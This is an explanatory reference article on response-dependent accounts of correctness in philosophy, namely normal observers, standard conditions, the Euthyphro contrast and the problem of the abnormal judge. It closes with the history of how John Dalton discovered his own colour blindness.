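# Response-dependent correctness: normal observers, standard conditions and the abnormal judge

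## Defining correctness by how normal judges respond

Response-dependence is the philosophical view that some kinds of judgment are correct when they match how normal observers would respond in standard conditions. On a response-dependent account of colour, an apple is red because of how it looks to people with normal sight in good light, and anyone who calls it red is correct if those people would too. Philosophers have proposed accounts of this kind for tastes, smells, beauty and moral value. AI developers do something similar when they train a reward model, which scores outputs, to predict which outputs people would prefer.

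At noon, outdoors, a ripe red apple looks red to nearly everyone. At night, under a sodium street lamp that gives off almost pure yellow light, the same apple looks a muddy brown or grey. People say that the apple is still red and that the lamp is a bad light for seeing colours. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, describe a green car that looks a peculiar grey in the artificial light of an underground garage. A driver may well work out that the car is green, since no car is that shade of grey, but it does not look green in that light.

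So some looks count towards an apple's colour and others do not. The same goes for viewers. If a colour-blind person sees no difference at noon between the apple and the leaves around it, other people do not revise their opinion of the apple. Put the two restrictions together and the result is this:

*x is red if and only if x would look red to normal observers in standard conditions.*

Crispin Wright calls a statement of this form a basic equation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out his work at length. The word "would" in the equation allows an apple to be red even if nobody ever sees it. The equation has three parts that can vary by subject, which *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) lists as a specified response, specified beings and specified conditions. For wrongness, the response might be disapproval.

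Philosophers disagree about which kind of response should define correctness. Wright prefers judgments to feelings or to how things look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism*, his reason is that concepts already shape these experiences, so someone without the concept of the funny could not be amused. David Lewis objected that if valuing a thing were only believing something about it, nothing in the concept would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude. The choice makes little difference for apples, where what people see and what they judge mostly agree.

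### Primary and secondary qualities

The idea is much older than its name. In the late seventeenth century, John Locke divided the qualities of bodies into primary ones, such as shape, number, motion and solidity, and secondary ones, such as colour, taste, smell and sound. However often you divide a grain of wheat, each piece still has some shape and solidity, whether or not anyone perceives it. Locke thought colour was different. The texture of a red stone's tiny particles gives it the power to produce a sensation of red in people who see it by daylight. He also claimed that the stone has no colour in the dark. One can accept the rest of his account without that claim, since a power can exist unused, and an apple in a closed cupboard would still look red if somebody opened the door.

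John McDowell gave a modern formulation in 1985. He argued that when we call a thing red, what we say is true, if it is true, in virtue of the thing's "disposition to present a certain sort of perceptual appearance". A disposition is a standing tendency that shows itself in the right circumstances, as a glass's fragility does when the glass falls.

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" four years later. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, quotes the original definition, on which a concept is response-dependent if it depends on, or is interdependent with, "concepts of our responses in certain specified conditions". "Interdependent" allows for circular equations like the one above, which has the word "red" on both sides. As Byrne and Hilbert point out, this circularity makes the equation useless for teaching the word to someone who has no idea what redness is. But a circular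 equation can still make a substantive claim. "Squareness is the disposition to look square" is just as circular, and it can't be empty if it is false, as most philosophers think it is.

Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, distinguishes two accounts of what would make such an equation true. On the first, which Johnston explored, redness is the disposition to look red. Johnston himself found a difficulty with this account. People want to say that the apple's being red causes it to look red, but if being red is a disposition to look red, then looking red is only the disposition showing itself. On the second account, which Pettit favours, "red" may refer to an ordinary physical property, perhaps a pattern in how a surface reflects light, and human responses explain why the word refers to that property and not to some other. The equation holds on both accounts, so both face the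 problem of the abnormal judge.

Byrne and Hilbert are more sceptical. They write that everyone can agree that cucumbers tend to look green; the dispute is over whether that tendency is the colour. They allow that equating the two might turn out to be correct for some well-chosen perceivers and conditions, but deny that philosophers can establish this by reasoning alone or by reflecting on ordinary visual experience. Their caution seems fair even for colour, which is supposed to be the easy case.

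### The Euthyphro contrast

Even when two things always go together, it can be an open question which depends on the other. The standard illustration comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro arrive at a definition of the pious as what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. On either answer, an act is pious if and only if the gods love it.

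Euthyphro's definition seems to commit him to saying that an act is pious because the gods love it. But when Socrates puts the question, he answers that the gods love it because it is pious, and the definition fails. Cohen, in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, explains the failure by pointing out that "because" is used in two ways. In "the gods love it because it is pious", it introduces the gods' reason for loving the act. In "it is pious because the gods love it", it introduces what qualifies the act to be called pious. If piety just is being loved by the gods, then piety cannot be their reason for loving anything. A rational god must love the act for some other feature, and Cohen concludes that the definition of piety should mention that feature instead.

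Wright borrowed the contrast for his own purposes. Compare the equation for red with one for square:

*x is square if and only if x would look square to normal observers in standard conditions.*

A table is square whatever anyone thinks of it, and people with good eyes in good light merely find this out. On the response-dependent view, however, whether a thing is red depends on what such people judge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (1998) says that our best judgments "determine" which things the concept red applies to, meaning that they make it so, whereas they "merely detect" which things are square. Judgments track a fact when they detect what holds independently of them.

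Cohen's point about reasons partly applies here. Normal observers call an apple red because something about its surface affects their eyes, not on the ground that they call it red. But if the account is right, their responses determine which surfaces the word "red" groups together, and a creature with different eyes might have grouped them differently.

Yates describes a test, which goes back to Wright, for telling which way the dependence runs. Defining standard conditions as whatever conditions let people see shapes correctly, and normal observers as whoever can identify shapes by sight, would make the equation for square true by fiat. The test therefore rules out such definitions and uses a plain description, in which the object is well lit and in full view and the observers are statistically normal. Under that description, one would have to check whether the equation for square is true,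 for example with a ruler. If the equation for red still holds because of what "red" means, that is at least the beginning of a case that judgments about red determine the facts. Pettit imposes much the same requirement, but whether anyone can supply the plain description for colour is a harder problem than it looks.

### Normal judges and ideal judges

"Suitable judges" can mean two different things. A normal judge is one whose responses are usual for some population. Who is normal is then a question of fact, which we could in principle settle by counting. Wright takes this approach to colour. He specifies the conditions that people ordinarily regard as statistically normal for looking at colours, and deliberately avoids ideal ones.

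An ideal judge is an imagined one who fully has the merits that real judges have only in part. The best-known example in ethics is the ideal observer, who has full information and no bias, and whose reactions determine what is right or good. In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, King distinguishes two kinds of response-dependent theory, dispositional accounts and fittingness accounts. Roughly, on a dispositional account, a painting's beauty depends on how certain observers would react to it, while on a fittingness account it depends on which reaction the painting merits.

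Whether the standard is set by normal judges or an ideal judge greatly affects who can be wrong. If normal judges set it, most of the population cannot be abnormal, because "normal" partly describes what most people are like. If an ideal judge sets it, every living person might fall short, and their agreement would prove little. Relying on majority judgement gives a clear answer, though one that may seem arbitrary, especially in morals. An ideal judge's verdict commands more respect, but nobody can consult it directly.

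### Why one judge can be wrong and the normal group cannot

Suppose that Ann looks at the apple at noon and sees it as the same brownish green as the leaves. The equation refers to normal observers in general, not to Ann in particular, so her response does not by itself determine the apple's colour.

1. The apple is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions.
2. Normal observers look at the apple at noon, and it looks red to them. So it is red. For them to be mistaken, the apple would have to look red to normal observers in standard conditions without being red, and the equation rules that out.
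3. Ann looks at the same apple in the same light and judges that it is not red. Since only the responses of normal observers appear in the equation, her judgment leaves the result of step 2 untouched.
4. The apple is therefore red and Ann is wrong, however carefully she looked.

Step 2 becomes much weaker if we replace "red" with "square". Normal observers may judge shape very reliably, but that reliability is a fact about their eyes, and we can describe what it would be like for all of them to be mistaken.

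For some subjects, the idea of universal error seems to make no sense. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, gives the example of comedy. It is hard to understand how a situation could be definitely funny if human beings could never, even in principle, recognise that it was. He contrasts this with science, where many people accept that the best methods, blamelessly followed, might still miss the truth. He adds that many would group morality with comedy, though others, such as those who ground moral truth in the will of God, would not.

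The group is protected from error only when it responds in standard conditions. A whole crowd standing under the sodium lamp can be wrong about the apple, and also about whether the lamp is a good light. The equation can also give the wrong answer when setting up the standard conditions changes the thing being judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. The chameleon turns green when someone turns on the light that an observer needs, so the equation gives the wrong colour for the animal in the dark. Wright avoids this problem by asserting the equation only for cases in which the standard conditions already hold. The four steps still hold under this restriction, since they concern an apple that people are already looking at in daylight.

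The normal observers also have to agree. Socrates raises this problem with Euthyphro before he asks about the order of dependence. The gods quarrel, and some of them love what others hate, so the same act would be both pious and impious. Euthyphro accepts an amendment, that the pious is what all the gods love, but this leaves every disputed act "both or neither". The same difficulty arises when a group of human judges is evenly divided. Wright says that people hesitate to regard either opinion as true in deep disagreements about what is funny.

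Wright's conditions for a good judgment of colour include that the judge attends to the object, has the concept, has normal visual equipment and has no doubt about any of this. Ann can be attentive, competent and free of doubt even though her eyes are unlike other people's. She cannot discover this difference by looking harder at the apple, because that only gives her more of the same responses.

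### Three ways to learn that one is abnormal

There seem to be three ways, and each can fail independently of the others. The scheme is this reference's own, not that of any philosopher named above, and it provides a common set of questions to ask about each case.

Ann can compare her judgments with those of other judges. Suppose she and her neighbours sort a basket of apples into red and green, and the neighbours agree with one another but not with her. This shows only that she differs from them, though it is probably how most people would expect to discover that their own judgments are abnormal. To conclude that she is the abnormal one, Ann needs some reason to think that her neighbours are normal and that the light is standard. Agreement among three neighbours from one family would be poor evidence that they are normal, because they might share an inherited defect.

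She can also notice conflicts among her own responses. Two apples might look the same to her by daylight and different by candlelight, or she might sort the same basket twice and get two results. She can then tell, without anyone else's help, that something went wrong at least once. But normal observers run into conflicts too. The sodium lamp changes how the apple looks to everyone, and Locke pointed out that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. A conflict is evidence of abnormality only if normal observers would not have it. A more serious problem is that an abnormal judge may find no conflict at all. If she always draws every boundary between colours a little to one side of where others draw it, her responses will be perfectly consistent.

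The third way is a physical or procedural test that does not rely on Ann's responses to the colours. Socrates mentions tests of this kind when he tells Euthyphro that people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic, about size by measuring and about weight by weighing. He says that people become enemies over what is just or unjust, good or evil, because they have no similar test to settle those disagreements. For colour, an instrument can show that two apples reflect different light when Ann sees no difference between them, and a laboratory can examine the genes for the light-sensitive pigments in her eyes.

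If colour is response-dependent, however, no such test can entirely replace normal observers. A weighing machine measures weight itself, but an instrument that measures reflected light does not measure redness until someone has worked out which patterns of light look red to normal people. Similarly, a gene marks someone as an abnormal observer only because people who carry it respond differently from most others. Ann can use the test without relying on her own responses or consulting her neighbours, but somebody must have consulted people like her neighbours beforehand.

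## What makes an observer of red normal and a condition standard

Ann cannot apply the basic equation for red until someone tells her what makes an observer normal and a condition standard. Philosophers usually try out their answers on red. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, states the response-dependent view as an identity, which in slightly simplified form is:

*redness = the disposition to look red to standard perceivers under standard conditions.*

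On this view, the formula must be true a priori, meaning that anyone who has the concept can know it by reflection, without examining apples. The response must involve a mental process, so sweating and digesting do not count. The formula also must not be true merely because of an empty specification, such as "the red-detecting subjects, whoever they are". Someone who offers that specification shows no knowledge of who those subjects are.

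Johnston allows two variations on the formula. A rigidified version ties redness to perceivers and conditions as they actually are. A relativised version drops the word "standard" and defines only red-for-these-subjects-in-these-conditions, which would suit someone who doubts that any standard perceivers exist.

Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, remark that an observer's being standard can count as one more condition of observation, which leaves only one thing to specify. That is fair as logic, but it hides a practical difference, since an observer can step out of sodium light but can't change her eyes by moving.

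### The chameleon and the provisional equation

The chameleon that turns from red to green when the light comes on shows where the basic equation goes wrong. Written out, the equation is:

*x is red if and only if, were conditions optimal, S would judge that x is red.*

For the animal in the dark, the left side is true and the right side is false. Johnston's own chameleon is green in the dark, but it senses when somebody is about to look and turns bright red before they do. He also gives a real example, rhodopsin, a light-sensitive chemical in the retina. It is crimson in near darkness, but light bleaches it first yellow and then transparent, so any light good enough for judging its colour probably changes the colour. We know it is crimson only because people can view it in very poor light.

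Wright's repair is to move the conditions to the front:

*If conditions are optimal, then x is red if and only if S judges that x is red.*

He calls this a provisional equation. With the light on, the chameleon is green and S judges it green, which fits the equation. With the light off, the equation implies nothing about the chameleon's colour. The drawback of this repair is that the equation also implies nothing about the colour of the apple in the closed cupboard. To conclude that the apple is red, one has to add that shutting a cupboard door does not change the colour of fruit, which is hardly controversial but doesn't follow from the equation.

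Johnston explains differently why the apple in the cupboard is red. He denies that having a disposition amounts to the truth of a statement about what would happen. A glass cup with the right packing inside is still fragile even though it would not break if someone struck it, because the packing only masks its fragility. A gold chalice is not fragile even if an angry angel stands ready to shatter it whenever it falls. For Johnston, a thing has a disposition if its intrinsic features would cause the response once we set aside such interference. In the dark, the shy chameleon's skin has the features that would make it look green, but the animal's shyness interferes with that response. Byrne and Hilbert mention a yellow face like Medusa's that kills anyone who looks at it and so never looks yellow. They note that philosophers usually take this, too, as a problem for the statement about what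 would happen, not for the disposition.

### Four conditions, and why square fails

A true provisional equation shows only that colour and judgment vary together. Wright therefore takes judgments to determine the facts only where an equation meets all four of his conditions, each of which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

The equation must be knowable a priori and substantial, so its description of the optimal conditions cannot amount to "whatever it takes for S to be right". Wright's description for colour is fairly concrete. The surface must be in full view, not too far away and more or less still, in the light found "out-of-doors and out-of-shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day". The observer must be lucid and know which object is in question, as well as having the attention, the concept and the "normal visual equipment" already mentioned.

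His independence condition forbids the description from assuming anything about the object's colour. One could not require, for instance, that the colour stay the same while S looks, because the object would then already have a colour before anyone judged it. The last condition, which Wright calls extremal, is that nothing else explains why the equation meets the other three. He illustrates it with pain. A person who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and this seems to be a priori, substantial and free of hidden assumptions. But judging that one is in pain does not put one in pain. The likely explanation is instead that people are directly aware of their own pains.

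Wright thinks that red meets all four conditions and that shape does not. To judge whether something is pear-shaped, S has to look from several sides, which takes time, and the object must not change shape meanwhile. Adding that requirement violates the independence condition. Wright considers avoiding the problem by having several observers stand around the object and judge it at the same moment, but shape then fails the a priori condition. A surface is roughly square if correct measurement would find four nearly equal sides and four nearly right angles, and where measurement and a glance disagree, the measurement decides the matter. As Wright puts it, "operational criteria dominate the visual". People learned from experience that good observers in good light mostly agree with measurement, and could not have learned it by reflecting on the concept of squareness.

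The contrast is convincing about square. It seems less certain that red passes, because meeting the demand for substance makes the a priori condition harder to meet. Anyone who understands "red" may know by reflection that red things look red in standard conditions. It is much less obvious that anyone could know by reflection alone that a cloudy noon is standard and a sodium lamp is not. The more detail Wright puts into the conditions, the more the equation looks like an empirical discovery.

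### Does "looks red" already use the concept red?

Johnston's formula has the word "red" on both sides, and Boghossian and Velleman turn this into a dilemma. According to the formula, when a fire hydrant looks red, people see it as disposed to look red. They ask whether the "red" inside the phrase "disposed to look red" stands for the same property as the whole phrase.

Suppose the "red" in "disposed to look red" names a second colour property, which Boghossian and Velleman call red*, rather than the redness being explained. Then things that are disposed to look red must sometimes look red*. The account was meant to show that colour experience is generally accurate, but it gives no reason to think that anything is red*. If "red" names the same property both times, the account explains redness in terms of redness. Boghossian and Velleman concede that circular accounts can be informative. Their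 deeper objection, which Byrne and Hilbert examine at length, is that this circularity would make it impossible to see any colour at all. To see a hydrant as red and not blue, one would have to see it as disposed to look red and not blue. To see that, one would have to see it as disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on without end.

Byrne and Hilbert answer with the example of Griffin, who is looking at a fire truck. If redness is the disposition to look red, then all the phrases in the series, however long, stand for the same property. Griffin only has to see that property, not work through the phrases, and does so by looking at the truck. Similarly, if Ben is the tallest man in the room, anyone who sees Ben sees the tallest man in the room, without having to measure anyone.

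The reply works as long as the formula only identifies a property. It would not help a philosopher who held that colours also look like dispositions. Boghossian and Velleman argue that they don't, because when someone switches on a light in a dark room, the light seems to reveal the colours rather than turn them on. Johnston agrees about steady colours, such as a canary's, but writes that the swirling colours on the back of a compact disc do look dependent on the light and on where one stands. He still thinks that a disposition could deserve the name "yellow".

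Ann would face the same difficulty even if Boghossian and Velleman were right that colour experience is in error on a grand scale. They still accept that some conditions for viewing colours are privileged. They suggest replacing "x is red" with "x is to be described as red", which holds if and only if x appears red under standard conditions, perhaps only by a convention about how to describe things in public. By that convention Ann would be misdescribing the apple, and she would still need some way to find out whether her eyes are standard.

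### The missing explanation

It seems natural to say that Ben believes the apple is red because it is red. Johnston based an objection on this remark, the missing-explanation argument. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) apply it to Wright's equation roughly as follows.

1. Ben believes that the apple is red because it is red.
2. If the equation is a priori, "the apple is red" is a priori equivalent to "anyone who looks at the apple attentively, in good light and so on, believes that it is red".
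3. If one statement explains something, any statement that is a priori equivalent to it explains the same thing.
4. So Ben believes that the apple is red because anyone who looks at it attentively, in good light and so on, believes that it is red.

Step 1 gives a cause of Ben's belief, his contact with a red apple, but Step 4 gives no cause, so Johnston concludes that the equation cannot be a priori. According to the notes, the argument does not affect a concept like the nauseating, since "it nauseates Ben because it is nauseating" never explained anything. It does threaten a good deal else, and *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines how it would apply to McDowell's account of value and to Euthyphro's view of piety. In the case of piety, it closely resembles Socrates's own objection.

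Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit answered Johnston in 1993, and Pettit's theory offers a way to keep both the equation and the explanation. Macdonald (2015) explains in *What is Colour?* that Pettit takes "red" to refer to the feature that actually makes a thing look red, the realiser, and not to the property of having some such feature. The name "Jack the Ripper" works similarly, since people used it for whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888. "Jack the Ripper committed them" sounds uninformative, but what that person did explains the deaths. Likewise, we may pick out redness by how it makes things look, while redness, according to *Response-Dependence Theories*, still causes them to look that way. Step 3 then fails, because replacing a name with an equivalent description can make an explanation uninformative without removing the cause.

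Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, accepts that Johnston's argument defeats the usual formulations of response-dependence and recommends one modelled on the move from behaviourism to functionalism about pain. Behaviourists took pain to be a tendency to wince and complain, whereas functionalists take it to be a state defined by its role, which includes causing that behaviour. If redness is similar, it can cause things to look red, just as pain can cause wincing.

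Johnston's 1992 paper raises a complication for anyone who identifies colours with the physical properties that realise dispositions to look coloured. A canary called Zinka and a lifelike photograph of her look the same yellow for different physical reasons. If yellow is a physical property, it must therefore be a disjunction of different physical features, and Johnston argues that such a disjunction explains Zinka's look no more directly than the disposition does. Macdonald objects that an account on which only the concept depends on human responses leaves out what drew people to response-dependence, the thought that colours themselves are less objective than shapes. She seems right that Pettit's answer abandons this thought. The loss matters little for the problem of the abnormal judge, because the responses of normal observers still settle which property "red" stands for.

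### The judge who has no doubts

Wright requires the observer to have normal eyes, attention and the rest, and also to be free of doubt that all these requirements hold. Suppose a friend falsely tells Ben that a hidden lamp is tinting the fruit bowl. Ben's eyes and the light are fine, but he declines to judge the apple red. Without the clause about doubt, the equation would be false, because the apple is red and Ben does not judge that it is.

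Before Ann suspects anything, she meets the last clause because she has no doubts, but she fails the one about normal visual equipment, so her judgment has no authority. A hypochondriac with perfect eyes who worries that he is colour-blind has no authority either, because he meets the equipment clause but fails the one about doubt. Freedom from doubt is therefore necessary for authority but not sufficient. Nor can Ann use the clause about doubt to test whether she qualifies, since an abnormal judge who suspects nothing will believe as sincerely as a normal one that every condition holds.

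This also limits how well Wright's account can explain knowledge of colour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains people's knowledge of the colours of things by their direct knowledge of their own judgments. Ann knows directly that she judges the apple not to be red, but she doesn't know directly that her judgment is one of those that count.

Most people never check whether they are normal observers or whether conditions are standard. In *Wittgenstein, Grammar and Response-Dependence*, Bowell describes relying on one's own responses as a background practice that people seldom notice until something goes wrong, as when volcanic ash spoils the light. This practice seems sensible, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn colour words without it. But it protects people from error only when something goes noticeably wrong.

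### Four ways of specifying "normal"

The discussion so far has relied on the phrase "normal visual equipment". Specifying the perceivers and conditions in a principled way is the main problem in the case of the abnormal judge. Byrne and Hilbert call this problem serious but set it aside because they think dispositional theories have deeper ones.

Johnston and Wright both forbid the "whatever it takes" specification, which defines a normal observer as anyone whose eyes let them get colours right. Ann and her neighbours could all accept this definition and go on disagreeing, with each side saying the other is not normal.

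A closed list of conditions, such as noon light, a clear view, no tinted glasses and no colour blindness, does better at first, but it can rule out only the sources of error that people have already found. Locke could not have excluded sodium lamps, which did not exist in his day, and an eye condition that nobody has yet described would pass as normal. Someone can also understand "red" without being able to recite the list, so it is hard to see how an equation containing the list could be a priori.

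Wright himself defines normal eyes and standard viewing conditions by the statistical majority. This definition is substantial, and it gives Ann a clear answer once someone has done the counting. But the result depends heavily on which population is counted. Light at noon on a cloudy summer's day is typical for that hour and weather, but it may well not be typical of the light in which people see most things, many of which they see indoors or in the evening. That hour and weather were presumably chosen because colours show up well then, which brings back the question of what it is for colours to show up well. Counting observers also leaves open what to say if the majority changes.

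Pettit's (1999) account, in *A theory of normal and ideal conditions*, is the most ambitious of the four. It begins with words that people learn by having someone point to examples. If such a word stands for a property, people ought to be inclined to apply it to things that have the property and to nothing else, at least in conditions that suit detecting it. This holds for any word learned by pointing, so his schema covers much more than colour. On his account, the way people correct themselves and one another determines what makes conditions suitable.

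After a few examples, a child who sees a tomato is spontaneously inclined to call it red. When responses later differ, between two people or between one person's judgments at different times, those involved hesitate. They take themselves to be talking about a single property, so they do not conclude that the tomato is red for one of them and brown for the other. They look for a factor that would explain the difference, such as a lamp, tinted glasses or something about one person's eyes, and discount the responses it affects. On this account, a factor is unfavourable if treating it as unfavourable would maximise expected long-run agreement, among people and across each person's own judgments over time.

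The criterion is not empty, because it is stated in terms of agreement rather than getting colours right. It is also open-ended, so people could add sodium lamps to the unfavourable factors as soon as the lamps began to cause disputes. It differs from a headcount because rose-tinted glasses are unfavourable even if most people in a room are wearing them. The wearers will disagree with everybody outside, and with their own earlier judgements once they take the glasses off. Ordinary speakers don't need any theory either. Pettit allows that they "may have no notion of normal conditions in their repertoire" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

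An abnormal judge can be a fully competent speaker on this account. Macdonald quotes a later paper by Pettit and Frank Jackson, on which competence with a word like "red" goes with believing that a thing is red if it seems red and there is no evidence of unfavourable influences. Ann forms her beliefs this way. She has no reason to hesitate until her neighbours disagree, and even then she cannot tell from their disagreement whether the interfering factor affects her or them.

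### Can agreement alone make a minority abnormal?

Suppose a hundred people sort fruit, and ninety-two consistently put a certain apple with the red things while eight consistently put it with the orange things. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of people, 4,214, or about 85 per cent, agree about the apple. Excluding either group would leave complete agreement among the rest, so the rate of agreement alone gives no reason to exclude the eight rather than the ninety-two. Pettit's criterion must therefore favour keeping more people's responses, which brings it close to the headcount it was meant to improve on. It must also hold fixed the distinctions that people are trying to draw, because a community that used one word for both red and green would have fewer disputes than ours.

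The search for an explanation offers some protection, because nobody can discount the eight simply for disagreeing when their disagreement is what needs explaining. If they all came from one village, ignoring villagers would raise agreement, but being from a village does not explain why an apple looks orange. If something in the village well turned out to damage the retina, that would explain it, and people could look for the same damage in anyone, including the ninety-two.

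This protection fails when the explanation applies equally to both sides. Suppose the eight are healthy but have a light-sensitive pigment tuned slightly differently from everyone else's. Their pigment explains why they differ from the majority, but the majority's pigment explains just as well why the majority differ from them. With a shifted response like this, the criterion can classify a minority as abnormal merely because discounting the minority leaves more people in agreement. The case is not merely hypothetical, because healthy observers do disagree about some colours.

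A loss of discrimination is different. If the eight cannot tell red apples from green ones by sight, and both words stay in use, they will have to guess or go by brightness. Their sortings will tend to conflict with one another's and with their own from the day before. If the other ninety-two deferred to them, agreement would fall. So the criterion gives us a reason to discount these eight that does not depend on their being few. The same reason applies to Ann, who sees no difference between the apple and its leaves.

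Someone defending Pettit could accept the result about shifted responses and deny that it is a fault, because "unfavourable" need not mean "defective". If the practice is meant to let people talk about one property, the minority's responses are a poor guide to the property the word has come to stand for, and there is nothing else for them to be wrong about. That seems a reasonable answer for apples, provided that nobody treats the eight as having defective eyes. Pettit and Jackson also allow that observers might not converge on any property, and then there would be no common standard for calling anyone abnormal.

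The other solution is Johnston's relativised formula, which defines one redness for the ninety-two and another for the eight. Nobody is then mistaken in calling the apple red or orange, as long as they speak only of their own colours. But one of the eight who orders red apples over the telephone still needs to know what the grocer means by "red".

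## How John Dalton found out that his colour vision was abnormal

The English chemist John Dalton, best known for his atomic theory, was twenty-six when he realised that he did not see colours as other people do. He described his case to the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society in October 1794, and the society printed the paper in 1798.

Dalton begins *Extraordinary Facts relating to the Vision of Colours* by saying that two people could have very different ideas of colour and still talk about colours without ever finding out. This could happen if the same object always made the same impression on each of them, and if objects that looked different to one looked equally different to the other. Dalton's vision did not meet the second condition. He did not notice this for years, and he thought readers would hardly believe that anyone could miss it.

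### Badly named colours

Dalton had always thought that people named several colours "injudiciously". He accepted the word "pink" for a pink flower, but when people called the flower red he thought they should have said blue, since pink and blue looked closely related to him and pink and red hardly at all. He knew the theory of light well and attributed his trouble with actual colours to confusion in their names. When he took up botany around 1790, he had to look at colours more carefully, and he would ask people in earnest whether a flower was blue or pink. They generally thought he was joking. In a letter that Lonsdale prints in full in *The Worthies of Cumberland* (1874), Dalton recalls that he used to join in the laughter and thought at the time that "we differed chiefly in words and not ideas".

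It was reasonable for Dalton to think that he and other people differed only in how they used colour names. If he says "blue" where a friend says "pink", they may see exactly the same thing and draw the line between the words in different places, as people do when they argue over whether turquoise is blue or green. More disagreements about names do little to weaken this explanation, because it covers them too. Dalton did have some evidence that didn't depend on names. Coats often seemed to him badly matched with their linings when other people saw nothing wrong, but it is easy to mistake that for a difference of taste.

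Lonsdale also tells a story in which Dalton saw a pair of silk stockings in a shop window in Kendal, took them for a bluish drab suitable for a Quaker, and bought them for his mother. She told him they were as red as a cherry and that she could never wear them to meeting. His brother Jonathan agreed with him, so she called in the neighbours, who agreed with her. According to Lonsdale, even this did not persuade Dalton that anything was wrong with his eyes. In the version that Hektoen International (2020) gives, the stockings are woollen and look grey to the brothers. Dalton's paper does not mention them, and Lonsdale was writing eighty years after it, so the story is best treated as an anecdote. If it is true, the brothers' shared defect put their mother in the minority until the neighbours arrived.

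### The geranium by candlelight

Dalton became convinced that his colour vision was abnormal when he happened to look at a pink geranium by candlelight in the autumn of 1792. In a letter of February 1794, however, he dates the discovery to the previous summer.

1. By day the flower looked almost exactly sky-blue to him. By candlelight he could see no blue in it, and it looked what he called red. Here he had a conflict among his own responses.
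2. He did not yet suspect his eyes. He assumed that candlelight changed the flower for everybody, as a sodium lamp changes the look of an apple. Only other people could tell him whether that was so.
3. He asked some friends to look. They all agreed that the flower was much the same colour as by day. This was a comparison with other judges, but he had asked them whether the flower changed, and they could answer that without naming its colour.
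4. His brother, however, saw the change. This was another comparison, and it made a momentary mistake or a passing illness an unlikely explanation.
5. Dalton concluded that his vision was unlike other people's, and that for some colours the difference between daylight and candlelight was far greater for him than for them.

A difference in vocabulary cannot account for the third step. Suppose that Dalton's "blue" and his friends' "pink" had been two words for the same impression. When candlelight changed that impression for him, it would have changed it for them too, and they would have reported the change, whatever words they used. Dalton then looked for the factor behind the discrepancy, as Pettit expects people to do.

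The geranium showed that Dalton saw colours differently from his friends, but not that his vision was the defective one. If anything, it suggested the opposite, because he saw a change that they missed. He joked in his letters that colour-blind people might one day be numerous enough to convince the others that "'tis they not we, who do not see things in a proper light". Isaac Dickinson, a colour-blind man in Whitehaven whom Lonsdale knew, was serious when he objected to the label and asked whether the colour blindness lay with the minority or the majority. This was a fair question that a headcount would not have answered very well.

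### Ribbons, a prism and a basket of wool

Nearly two years after observing the geranium, Dalton began a proper investigation, with help from a friend who knew both the theory of colours and their usual names. He used a prism to spread sunlight into a band in a dark room. He found that most people distinguish six colours in the band, whereas he saw two or at most three. His "yellow" included everything that others called red, orange, yellow and green. This test comes closer to a physical one, since the prism separates the light and the viewer only has to say where one colour ends and the next begins, but it still relies on what the viewer sees.

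Next he compared ribbons and everyday objects, by daylight and by candlelight. Crimson wool looked the same to him as dark blue wool. The upper side of a laurel leaf looked to him like a good match for a stick of red sealing wax, and he could hardly have told a stocking spotted with blood from one spotted with dirt. But he could tell the greens of different leaves apart as well as most people, and some drabs that others thought nearly alike looked very different to him.

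Dalton also remembered reading a report from 1777 about a family named Harris, in the Cumberland port of Maryport, some of whom "could not distinguish colours". He sent a list of questions to an acquaintance there, a shoemaker named Joseph Dickinson. Dickinson put them to one of the surviving brothers and then added a test of his own. He filled a basket with worsted in almost every shade and asked Harris to pick out the colour nearest to blood. Harris picked a dark green. He said that near a slaughterhouse he recognised blood only by its wetness and its little bubbles. Because Harris only had to choose a piece of wool, an unusual use of colour words could not explain the result.

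Dalton followed this up in 1794 with about twenty coloured ribbons. He asked Dickinson not to let Harris see Dalton's remarks on them, in case they influenced Harris's answers. Harris's answers agreed with Dalton's.

Dalton eventually knew of nearly twenty people who saw as he did, none of them women. Like him, they had supposed that the names of colours were confused. He found two among twenty-five of his pupils, or 8 per cent. *Color blindness* gives the same figure for red-green colour blindness in men of northern European descent, and 0.5 per cent for women. However, twenty-five pupils are too few for the match to mean much.

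### The fluid in Dalton's eyes

Dalton also thought he had found the cause. When he looked at pink things by candlelight through a sky-blue liquid, they turned light blue, which is how they looked to him by day. He inferred that one of the fluids in his eyes was blue and absorbed much of the red and green light. He settled on the vitreous humour, the jelly that fills the eyeball, because he thought people would have noticed a tint anywhere else. Pink things reflect mostly red and blue, so by day mainly the blue would get through. Candlelight contains relatively more orange, which would outweigh the blue. In an ordinary eye the red would dominate in both lights, so the geranium would hardly seem to change.

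Nobody could check Dalton's hypothesis while he was alive, so he left instructions for his eyes to be examined after his death, as a review of *John Dalton's Colour Vision Legacy* recounts. The day after he died in 1844, a doctor named Ransome drained the fluid and found it perfectly clear. According to McGill University, Ransome also looked through one of the eyeballs and noticed no filtering of colours, so the hypothesis was wrong.

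The real cause lay in the retina, which in most people has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, called cones. Their pigments, loosely called red, green and blue, respond best to long, middle and short wavelengths respectively. In *Molecular Genetics of Inherited Variation in Human Color Vision* (1986), Nathans, Shows and colleagues examined the DNA of twenty-five men with red-green deficiencies and traced the condition to alterations in the genes for the red and green pigments. Those genes are on the X chromosome, and a man has only one, so he has no spare copy. This explains why Dalton had heard of no women with the condition.

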